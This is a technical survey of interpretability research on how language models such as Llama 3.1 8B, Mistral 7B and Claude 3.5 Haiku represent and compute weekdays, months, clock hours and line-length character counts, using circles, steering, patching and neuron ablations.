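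One possible reason is that the edit writes along the probe's directions, which can differ from those in which the model stores the day. In the earlier example, "cat" lay along (1, 0), "happy" lay along (0.6, 0.8), and the clean probe for "cat" was (1, −0.75). Writing "cat" with the pseudoinverse of that probe adds (0.64, −0.48) to the hidden state, which is 1 unit of "cat" plus −0.6 units of "happy". Editing with a weekday probe could also change other features, and these side effects might differ between layers.

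An autoencoder learns its directions by reconstructing hidden states, so those directions may be closer to the ones the model uses. Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder finds "truer", or at least more robust, features. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one autoencoder, one model and one task.

### Sufficient, but perhaps not necessary

The edits show that two coordinates are enough for the model to work out the new answer when the rest of the weekday token's hidden state is average. They don't show that the model needs those coordinates.

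If Mistral stored the day both on the circle and as seven separate directions elsewhere in the hidden state, the edit would set the circle to Thursday and replace the second copy with an average of all seven days. The circle would then determine the answer, even though the model might rely entirely on the second copy in an ordinary run. Engels and colleagues averaged the rest of the hidden state because such backup copies could interfere with the edit.

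Another of their comparisons suggests that the hidden state also encodes the day outside the circle. They copied all five principal components from a run with the new day and left everything else unchanged. These components contain the plane of the circle, yet this patch usually did worse than the circle edit, probably because the model used traces of the old day that remained in the rest of the hidden state.

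To test whether the circle is necessary, we would erase it and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, amnesic probing removes the dimensions that a probe selects, and mnestic probing removes all the others. The circle edit is mnestic, and Engels and colleagues report no amnesic version for the calendar sums.

In *Shape Happens*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) looked for shapes in the hidden states of temporal expressions. When they added noise to the subspaces they had found, accuracy on a reasoning task fell from 81% to 45%. Adding noise to random subspaces changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The model evidently uses information in the subspaces they found, but the test doesn't show whether the shape of that information matters, because noise destroys information of any shape.

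Even evidence of sufficiency can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how a patch can have the intended effect through a direction that the model normally doesn't use. Suppose a two-coordinate state is (1, 0) for one input and (−1, 0) for another. The first coordinate has no effect on the rest of the network. Changing the second would change the output, but it is always 0. Replacing the first state's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the second state's component turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). This changes the output, although the model was using neither coordinate to tell the inputs apart.

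The circle edit is partly protected against this. A direction that hardly varies between prompts gets little weight in the top principal components, so the probe can make little use of it.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

The formula for the edit accepts any angle, including one halfway between two days. If the circle represents time continuously, that point should mean something like midnight. If it holds only seven positions, the curve between them is just something that researchers draw. (Either answer is compatible with an irreducible two-dimensional feature, as Engels and colleagues define it, because the definition doesn't require continuity.)

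The shifts towards the neighbouring day with "very early" and "very late" are one sign of continuity, and "morning" and "evening" have similar effects. In the autoencoder's plane, tokens for "weekend" fall between Saturday and Sunday, and on the corresponding circle of months, "winter" falls between December and January. These two placements are weaker evidence of continuity, because a word similar to two neighbours tends to land between them in any arrangement.

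### Steering along a fitted curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed case that the route around the ring matters. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and took hidden states at the last token after layer 28 of 32. They averaged the states of all prompts with the same answer, then fitted a smooth closed curve, a periodic cubic spline, through the seven averages. The curve represents the answer γ, whereas Engels and colleagues edited the starting day α.

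They also built a second curve from the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. When Llama answers "Friday", most of the remaining probability tends to go to Thursday and Saturday, so the seven average outputs also form a ring. Distances along the two curves have a correlation of 0.99. Straight-line distances between the hidden states have a lower correlation with distances along the output curve, 0.89.

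To steer the model from one answer to another, they replaced the hidden state with 50 points in turn, either along the curve or along a straight line:

$$\pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)u_0 + t u_1\big), \qquad \pi_{\text{line}}(t) = (1-t)h_0 + t h_1$$

Here $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the average states for the two days, $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their positions along the curve, $s$ converts a position into a hidden state, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1.

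On a unit circle with Monday at (1, 0), the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre. The midpoint of the arc is (0.22, 0.97), halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving Llama's hidden state along the arc shifts probability from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving it along the line makes probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, tokens that aren't days are sometimes more likely than any day.

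Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs deviated from the output curve during steering. The total deviation was 0.34 when they steered along the curve and 0.93 when they steered along the line. Steering along the curve had an advantage of similar size for months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

They then chose a path along the output curve and had an optimiser search for hidden states that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The resulting path bent towards the curve in the hidden states, with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. This is good evidence that the curve's shape matters at layer 28, because the optimiser received only target outputs.

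This result is much weaker evidence that the points between days represent anything. An output that splits the probability evenly between Monday and Tuesday reflects uncertainty between two answers, and any smooth function can pass through such a mixture as it moves from one to the other. The target curve is also interpolated between seven average outputs, so an output can count as "natural" even if the model never produces it without intervention.

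### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested the gaps directly and concluded that the days behave like seven separate states. They used the spline construction of Wurgaft and colleagues, and their main results are also for Llama 3.1 8B.

Their first test relies on a finding by Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. There are regions in which a small change to a hidden state barely affects the output, separated by boundaries where it has a large effect. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) studied such regions in GPT-2 Large by taking two texts that differed only in the last token and gradually blending the early hidden state of one into that of the other. For some pairs, the output switched abruptly but stayed almost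 constant before and after. The switch was sharper when there were more layers between the blend and the measurement. The switch disappeared when they held the outputs of the MLP layers fixed, but changed little when they held the attention outputs fixed.

If real hidden states sit on such plateaus, a continuous weekday ring should be about equally sensitive all the way round, while seven separate states should produce seven insensitive spots with sensitive stretches between them.

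Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They avoided calendar sums here because those prompts lead the model to output a day name, which might itself make the response look discrete. The seven day names get 74% of the next-token probability in the sums and 2% in the sentences. The researchers steered the weekday token around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect at the end of the sentence.

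The output changed in steps, staying nearly flat around each day and moving quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 instead made the output change much more smoothly. After an edit at layer 2, the difference between flat and steep stretches also grew from layer to layer, so it doesn't arise only in the final conversion to scores.

They then measured sensitivity more directly with the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each output coordinate changes with a tiny change in each input coordinate. Its Frobenius norm measures its overall size across all directions. They calculated this norm at 56 angles and 17 radii and found seven minima, one at each day. The minima extend outwards beyond the ring, forming the spokes that the paper describes.

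The table shows how many times more sensitive the later hidden state is to changes made between days than to changes made at them:

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

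The effect is large only for movement along the ring. Across all directions, Llama is just 12% more sensitive between days, and GPT-2 XL shows almost no difference. The step-like response to steering is well supported in the two larger models, but the claim that the gaps between days are outside the network's usual range of states rests on a much smaller effect.

Weekday names could also be distorting the measurement. Steering around the ring strongly changes the scores of the weekday tokens, even in sentences where they are unlikely to come next. Gupta and colleagues therefore removed 14 weekday tokens from the output and recalculated the response. It became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens showed the same pattern, and the tokens with the strongest sevenfold rhythm were not especially similar to the weekday tokens.

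The step-like response is consistent with the smooth one that Wurgaft and colleagues found. Gupta and colleagues reproduced both with the same calendar questions. The response was step-like when they steered the starting day at layer 2 and smooth when they steered the answer at layer 28. The two experiments differ in the token and the quantity steered as well as the layer, which is unavoidable because the last token contains no answer at layer 2. Even so, smooth steering near the output is weak evidence about how the model treats the starting day in earlier layers.

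### Time of day lies in another direction

The second test goes back to "very early" and "very late". Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}.", with 22 clock hours and all seven days, and examined the hidden states at the weekday token. These states varied with the hour mostly along the first principal component, and with the day mostly in the plane of the second and third. The hour's main direction was nearly perpendicular to the weekday plane, at 88 degrees.

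A little of the variation fell within the plane, in the direction Engels and colleagues had described, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If a day's 24 hours filled the arc between neighbouring days, 6.3 degrees would equal about three hours, and a time just before midnight would move a point nearly halfway to the next day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

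They also checked whether the position on the ring affects the hour the model predicts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the weekday up to halfway towards its neighbour, and the average predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then made a change of the same size along the direction that separates "late" from "early", after removing the part of that direction that runs along the ring. The predicted hour moved 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign of the change.

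This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because it doesn't depend on how we interpret low sensitivity. The model represents the time of day at the weekday token and uses it, but stores it almost entirely off the ring. The small shifts in the plots of Engels and colleagues are real, but the model doesn't seem to get the time of day from them.

### Uncertain days move inwards

Points between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the pair of adverbs from "always" and "never" to "sometimes" and "sometimes", and read the hidden state at the full stop.

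As the balance between the two days became more even, the points moved towards the centre along one day's spoke. At an even split they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty, but their angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. When the sentence favoured the other day, most points lay along that day's spoke instead. Five other ways of wording the uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same general pattern.

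This is expected of any reasonable code when the days are two or three apart. A sentence that allows only Monday or Thursday rules out Tuesday and Wednesday, so its hidden state shouldn't pass through them along the ring. Neighbouring days are a more informative test because no day lies between them, but the result there is less clear. Their two spokes are so close that the points don't separate cleanly into two groups.

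An appendix by Wurgaft and colleagues supports the idea that uncertainty has its own dimension. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to add as many as 20 days, and it became less sure of the answer as the number grew. When they grouped the prompts by the size of the number, each group formed its own circle, and the circles stacked into a curved cylinder. Steering around a circle for larger numbers still moved the answers through the week in order, but the probability was spread more widely across the days.

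### Weekdays in ordinary text

The gaps might contain another concept that nobody has thought to test. To look for one, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used about a third to find the plane of the ring and analysed the other 32,799 in that plane.

Hidden states for the same day have a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart, so hidden states seem to fill the gaps between days. But the preceding text could be shifting all seven days in the same direction, which would blur the ring without rotating it.

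To distinguish the two possibilities, Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average of the seven versions from each one. This removes the main effect of the context, much as averaging over positions isolated the text component in GPT-2. A rotation of the ring would remain after the subtraction, because it moves Monday and Thursday in different directions.

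After the subtraction, the spread fell to 0.23 radii and the points formed seven distinct clusters. Context therefore mostly shifts the ring as a whole. Some spread remains, so small turns are possible, but there is no sign in the excerpts of a concept that regularly places a day halfway to the next. The excerpts can't be used to test "weekend", because they all end in one of the seven day names.

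### How far the result reaches

Gupta and colleagues dispute only the meaning of the space between the days, not that the days lie in order around a ring or that interventions on the ring can change the answer. They acknowledge several limits to their case.

The spline is one source of uncertainty. It passes exactly through the seven averages, but its path between them depends on the fitting method, and another path might have lower sensitivity. The researchers reply that the same uncertainty affects anyone who steers along a fitted curve. Researchers also don't yet know what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably indicates a hidden state the model would normally produce.

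The most important limit is the choice of concept. Text names only seven days, so a model has little use for representations of points between them, and weekdays may be among the least likely concepts to form a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous quantities such as colour for future work. The finding shouldn't be extended to every curve in a hidden state until someone runs the same tests on a continuous quantity.

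For the weekday sums, the circle functions still compactly describe where the seven days lie. They also assign a point to *x* = 2.5, halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, but nobody has yet found the model using that point.

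## The same calendar sums computed in base 10

Moving the starting day around its circle changes the answer, but this doesn't prove that the model adds on the circle. It could use the circle only to tell the days apart, then convert the day to a number and add normally. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B does something like this. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and then maps 14 to February.

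The finding was unexpected because the model represents weekdays and months as circles. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes that researchers expected the model to use these circles to add.

Llama's mistakes fit the new account. Feucht and colleagues asked questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with numbers up to twice the length of the cycle. Counting January and Monday as 1, they sorted the questions by whether the sum runs past the end of the cycle:

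| Task | Questions | Right, sum within the cycle | Right, sum past the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours (24-hour clock) | 1,152 | 100% | 60.6% |

On a circle, adding four months is the same rotation from November as from January, so a model that added by rotating should be no less accurate on sums that run past December. These sums also tend to involve larger numbers, which may be harder anyway, but that can't fully explain the errors, because Llama gets only about two thirds of these sums right even with numbers from one to twelve.

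### Distributed alignment search

To find where the model holds each quantity, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method starts from a causal model, which here is a short procedure with named variables that takes a starting month and a number and produces an answer. It then looks for a subspace of the hidden state, spanned by a few directions, that plays the role of one of these variables.

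The test is a kind of patching: a swap that copies only what lies in the subspace from a source prompt into a base prompt. With "three months after January" as the source and "one month after July" as the base, the causal model predicts what should happen:

| What the subspace should hold | Question after the swap | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting month | one month after January | February |
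| Number | three months after July | October |
| Answer | (the source's answer replaces the base's) | April |

If the columns of a matrix *R* are *k* perpendicular directions of length 1, the swap is

$$h^{*} = h_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}\left(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\right)$$

where $RR^{\top}$ picks out the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. The search makes many such swaps and adjusts *R* by gradient descent so that the model gives the predicted answers as often as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed. Interchange accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the swap produces the predicted answer.

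Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show why swapping single neurons isn't enough. The network computes "*p* and *q*" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold $h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q$ and $h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. When the network runs on *p* = 0, *q* = 1, with $h_1$ copied from a run where both inputs are 1, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". If $h_1$ were the network's copy of *p*, the output would become "true". The two neurons actually hold *p* and *q* rotated by 20 degrees. If the rotation is undone before the first coordinate is swapped, the network behaves as the causal model predicts.

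A search for directions that change the answer may also find some that the model doesn't normally use, which is the illusion described in the previous section. Feucht and colleagues began each search inside the principal components that hold at least 90% of the variance, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. They drew all their pairs from questions that Llama answers correctly. There are only 70 such questions for weekdays, so the 512 test pairs mostly recombined questions the search had already seen.

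### The inputs meet at layer 18

Patching whole hidden states gave the rough route. The number reaches the last token at about layer 15 and the starting day or month follows, with the answer in place there from about layer 18. Distributed alignment search then narrowed this down to one MLP. These are the interchange accuracies for the best subspaces at layer 18:

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Number, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
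|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For months and weekdays, each subspace has eight dimensions out of 4,096. Just before the MLP, a swap can change the month without changing the number, or change the number without changing the month. Just after the MLP, a swap can change the answer, so the MLP must do a large part of the calculation. In plain addition, the two inputs don't separate nearly as well, so the evidence that the inputs are represented separately before the MLP is weakest for the task that should be the simplest.

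If this MLP rotated a month circle, we would expect the answer to appear on a month circle right after it. But Feucht and colleagues could read the circle for the answer at the last token only from layers 22 to 25. For several layers in between, the model has the answer in some other form.

### Carrying a sum from one prompt to another

To find out what that form is, they joined the answer subspaces for months and for plain addition, then copied the contents from a month prompt into an addition prompt. With "three months after November" as the month prompt, the addition prompt might produce 2 if the subspace holds "February", and should produce 14 if it holds the unwrapped sum.

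The interventions produced the unwrapped sum 63% of the time, and sometimes that sum plus 100. Llama often computes the right sum even when it then names the wrong month.

The transfer works in the other direction too. When Feucht and colleagues copied the contents from "5 + 9 =" into a month prompt, Llama tended to answer "February". This worked best at layer 18 and broke down for larger sums, with errors much like those Llama makes on ordinary month questions. So much of the difficulty seems to come from converting the number into a month. They didn't study how Llama does this conversion.

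The order of the two steps is clearest with hours because the answer is itself a number. Patching from hour prompts into addition prompts at intermediate layers produces the unwrapped sum, while patching at later layers produces the wrapped hour. For ten hours after 18:00, the outputs are 28 and 4, respectively.

The searches for the subspaces never involved transfers between tasks, so these results are less likely than the interchange accuracies to be an artefact of the search. However, with a result of 63%, the model may also reach the answer in other ways.

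Weekdays are harder to number than months because people disagree about which day is day 1, and Llama's numbering is strange. The patching results made most sense with Monday as 5, but the steering experiment below gave the most consistent results with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues chose both numberings because they fitted the results, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

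### Last digits on several circles

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on prompts of the form "a+b=" to predict the cosine and sine of the sum for many different periods. At layer 18, the periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out, as they do in other work on Fourier features, and the signal for longer periods was strong but less sharp. The same probes also revealed circles in the calendar prompts, which were not in their training data.

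A worked example in Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the team's own summary for the interpretability company where much of the work took place, adds 6 and 8 separately on each circle. With August as the 8, it looks like this:

| Period of the circle | August | Six | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The first three circles determine only the last digit. They put 4 (April) and 14 (February) at the same points, so they don't distinguish the two months. The circle of period 20 puts those two numbers on opposite sides.

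To test whether the model uses these circles, Feucht and colleagues rotated the hidden state on every circle to the angle for a chosen number. Setting the circles to 6 should make Llama answer "June" whatever the question was. For questions about months, they used circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Averaged over questions, the answers followed the chosen number, and the method also worked for weekdays and hours.

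The intervention was much less reliable for individual questions. It mostly failed on "three months after January" but worked for most targets on "seven months after January". It also needed circles ten times their natural size, which is why Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in a footnote to its summary. Circles that strong could overwhelm information that would otherwise decide the answer. The experiment therefore shows that later layers respond to the base-10 circles in calendar questions, but not how much those circles matter in an ordinary run.

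For weekdays, the steering used only the periods 2, 5 and 10. These are enough to pick out one of seven targets, but they can't distinguish all the sums Llama has to handle. For example, "one day after Monday" and "five days after Sunday" give 2 and 12, which share a last digit but have different answers. Presumably a circle with a longer period or some other part of the hidden state separates them.

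### Twenty-eight neurons

Each neuron in the MLP adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the hidden state. Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's vector lies in the answer subspace for addition. Using a threshold set by eye, they identified 28 neurons at layer 18, or 0.2% of the layer's neurons. The same threshold gave 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

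They then switched neurons off. In the table, the numbers to be added run through one cycle for the calendar tasks and from 1 to 100 for addition:

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 left on in this MLP | The 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

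Switching off these 28 neurons lowers accuracy far more than switching off the rest of the MLP. This is the best evidence that calendar sums and plain sums share a mechanism, and it doesn't depend on how we number the days. But accuracy without the 28 neurons stays well above chance, so other parts of the model can partly compensate for them. On plain sums, the extra errors when only the 28 are left on come mostly from large numbers. Feucht and colleagues think they may have missed some neurons with long periods.

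The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. An MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two quantities, each computed from the hidden state. For one period-5 neuron, the first quantity is large when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is large when the number added leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product is large when both conditions hold, in which case the sum also leaves a remainder of 1. No single neuron covers every case, but the vectors from one group add up to a vector that points roughly at the right place on the circle.

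This is a good candidate for the multiplication that connects the two inputs to their sum, which Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that depends mainly on the hour and another that depends mainly on the number. The separation is less clean on plain addition, where both factors of all 28 neurons mix the inputs.

Two neurons handle odd and even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) had already reported separate groups of MLP neurons for the different digits of a sum. Grouping neurons by period is slightly different, because periods 2, 5 and 10 all concern the last digit.

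### What a list of α, β and γ misses

These results create a problem for explanation via regression. The usual list for a calendar sum contains functions of the starting month α, the number β and the correct answer γ. None of these is the unwrapped sum. Take three cells of the month grid, with angles measured from 0 and January counted as 1:

| Question | Unwrapped sum | γ | Angle on the γ circle | Angle on the circle of period 10 |
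|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months after January | 3 | March | 90° | 108° |
| Four months after November | 15 | March | 90° | 180° |
| One month after December | 13 | January | 30° | 108° |

Any function of γ gives the first two cells the same value, because both answers are March. The circle of period 10 places those two cells 72 degrees apart and puts the first and third cells at the same point, even though their answers differ. If the MLP at layer 18 writes to this circle, a regression on γ has no term for that output.

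Unfortunately, the regression could still look successful. Suppose a hidden state contained nothing but base-10 circles for the unwrapped sum, and we regressed it on functions of γ over the full grid of 144 month prompts. The γ functions would absorb a surprising amount:

| Actual component, a function of the unwrapped sum | Closest function of γ | Share of the variance it would explain |
|---|---|---|
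| Circle of period 10 | γ circle (period 12) | 77% |
| Circle of period 5 | 2γ circle (period 6) | 33% |
| Odd or even | γ odd or even | 100% |

The periods 10 and 12 are close, and the sums only run from 2 to 24, so the angles on the two circles don't diverge much. Parity matches exactly because subtracting 12 never changes whether a sum is odd or even. Even the full set of one-hot functions for α, β and γ would explain only 82% of the period-10 circle and 44% of the period-5 circle.

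The three γ functions in this table are the same three that Liao found in Llama 3 8B's month sums at layer 25. They may partly reflect a base-10 sum, or they could be genuine functions of the month, since the conversion to a month is probably well under way by layer 25. Liao's last step did allow for the unwrapped sum by fitting one-hot functions of α + β, but only to what the γ functions had left unexplained.

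A regression that includes both kinds of circle and compares them layer by layer, starting at layer 18, could settle this. The coloured grids could also help, because both kinds of component produce diagonal stripes, but the stripes for 3 and 15 should have different colours if the sum is unwrapped.

Any method of addition could produce a γ circle, and Llama 3.1 8B seems to compute its γ circle from circles unrelated to the calendar. This also fits the results of Wurgaft and colleagues, who steered the answer along its circle at layer 28 of the same model, because the conversion has already happened by that layer.

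### Training the circles directly

In November 2026, an overlapping team, Todd, Haklay and colleagues, tested the account in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B harder month questions, with numbers as high as 95, and it got 36.3% right. They then trained two versions of a small set of added weights on questions with sums up to 24. They trained one on the correct months in the usual way. They gave the other no correct months and trained it only to move the layer 18 hidden states for the starting month and the number closer to ideal circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20.

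The second version reached 73.3%, slightly better than the 71.9% from ordinary training. Ordinary training is just as informative about base 10. It made no reference to circles, yet it raised the R² of the base-10 circles for the sum by an average of 0.23, compared with about 0.04 for other periods.

Todd and colleagues then copied the sharpened circles into the original model, prompt by prompt. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size did no better. Copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most recovered most of the gain. Training on the circles evidently changed something outside them that mattered more. This would make sense if the weak step is the conversion from large sums to months, because cleaner inputs wouldn't fix that step. Still, this account of the mechanism is incomplete, because it didn't predict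 which directions produce the improvement.

### Beyond one model

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B and warn against assuming that other models add calendar dates the same way. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. Its prompts don't state the number to add. In one prompt, a conference runs between January 13 and March 13, the same length of time as between May 13 and a date the model has to complete, for which the correct month is July.

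Arora and colleagues split the last token's hidden states into main effects and interactions, as Song and Zhong did for position and text, but used three months as the inputs. The answer depends on all three months together, so any component for it must lie in the three-way interaction. In Llama 3.1 8B, this interaction became ordered by the answer at layers 17 to 18, and removing it from around those layers onward sharply reduced accuracy. When they kept only this interaction and the overall mean at a later layer, the right month was among the model's top three answers more often than in an ordinary run.

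They found a similar progression in six other models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, though it was more gradual in Gemma. In Llama 3.1 8B, they could also take the component for the length of time from questions about hours and put it into questions about months with little loss. This supports the location of the key step and the idea that different calendar tasks share parts. It is not evidence for or against base 10, because they measured the order of the answers modulo 12. An unwrapped sum would also score well on that measure, for the same reason that it can be mistaken for a γ circle.

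It's also unclear whether the finding applies to the 2024 experiments of Engels and colleagues, which used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Levy and Geva found base-10 digit circles in both models, so both have representations that base-10 addition could use. But the 2024 prompts had different wording and smaller numbers. Llama 3 8B also got all but one of the month sums right, so it doesn't show the pattern of errors that first suggested unwrapped sums in Llama 3.1. Mistral's γ circle appears as soon as there is any sign of the answer, which might mean that the model doesn't compute the sum in base 10 first, or might only reflect the same 77% overlap. Running the addition probes on the 2024 prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

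## Counting characters and comparing numbers: when the curve is used

Llama represents months on a circle but seems to add them on other circles, so the most visible shape in a plot may not be the one a model uses to calculate. Two studies of how models compare quantities raise the same issue. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes attention heads that compare two quantities by rotating one curve relative to another. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that also represents numbers on a curve but compares them along straight directions.

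### Counting towards the end of a line

Many emails, scanned articles and source files break their lines at a fixed width. To predict such text, a model has to detect when the next word won't fit. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. In their main example, lines can hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop it needs ten characters, so the model should start a new line. The input doesn't specify token lengths or the line width, so the model has to work out both.

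The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the hidden states after layer 2 for each count of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150, and ran PCA on the averages. The averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six components to reach 95% of the variance. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the same count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own suggests that the count is stored along one direction.

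They also had a dictionary of ten million features learned by a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of these features tile the curve. Each is active over one range of character counts, for example from about 35 to 55 or from 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. At most counts two features are active, and their mixture gives a point on the curve between them. Rebuilding the 150 averages from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Dictionaries of other sizes produced very similar ranges, so the tiling is probably not an accident of one training run.

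The curve is a simpler description than ten overlapping features, but Gurnee and colleagues found the features first. They had initially tried using only probes and patching but made no progress, partly because they started with one-dimensional regressions and partly because they were predicting the wrong quantities.

Two interventions tested whether the model uses this subspace. Erasing it at one early layer raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, they then replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count *c*:

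$$h^{*} = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Making this edit within the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They edited three early layers and adjusted the count at the previous token to match. The second test is more specific than the first, but it covers only one prompt.

### Why the curve bends

One reason Gurnee and colleagues give for the curve is resolution. Suppose neighbouring counts must be 1 apart to stand out from noise. On a line, 150 counts span 149 units, so some vectors must be very long. Transformers rescale hidden states before each layer, which works against long vectors. On a circle with the same spacing, the vectors have a length of about 24. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction reduces the length to 0.71 but requires 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions is a compromise between vector length and the number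 of dimensions.

The compromise produces a pattern called ringing, which appears in Haiku's count vectors. Ideally, the vector for 42 would be similar to those for nearby counts and unrelated to the rest. Six dimensions are too few for this, so the best approximation keeps only the largest waves in the ideal pattern. As a result, the similarity drops below zero and then rises above it again as the counts get further from 42.

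Ringing alone is weak evidence of a special code for counting, for the same reason that GPT-2's spiral of positions was. Gurnee and colleagues mention that spiral as an early example, and they also got ringing from a simulation without language. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled all the others.

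The resolution argument also lacks a direct test. Probes with a separate output for each of the 150 counts had a typical error of 5 characters. If the counts were spread evenly, the linear probe's R² of 0.985 would also mean an error of about 5 characters. So a single direction seems to give the count about as precisely as the more flexible probes.

Attention heads build the curve by adding together outputs that are each nearly straight. In the first layer, each of five important heads writes almost along one ray. One of these heads attends to the last line break for about four tokens after it, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough token count, which the head converts to characters at about four per token and adjusts for unusually long or short tokens. Together, the five heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers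 reach 0.97.

### Turning one curve against another

The other reason for the bend is what it lets an attention head do. A head determines how much the current token takes from an earlier one by multiplying each hidden state by a learned matrix and taking the dot product:

$$\text{score} = (W_Q\,h_{\text{now}}) \cdot (W_K\,h_{\text{earlier}})$$

Here the current token holds the character count, and the earlier token, a line break, holds the line width on a separate curve. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for both quantities and compared the probes' directions. In the hidden states, the directions for a count and a width were most similar when the two numbers were equal, with a cosine of only about 0.25. When they applied the matrices of certain heads, which they call boundary heads, the cosine came close to 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend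 to the line break when the line is almost full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

A toy version shows why this needs more than a line. Put counts and widths on the same circle at 2 degrees per character, and let a head turn the count forward by 16 degrees, or 8 characters. The alternative is to store both as plain numbers on a line, so that the score is their product:

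| Characters left | Product, width 50 | Product, width 100 | Turned circle, either width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,500 | 8,000 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 2,100 | 9,200 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 0.96 |

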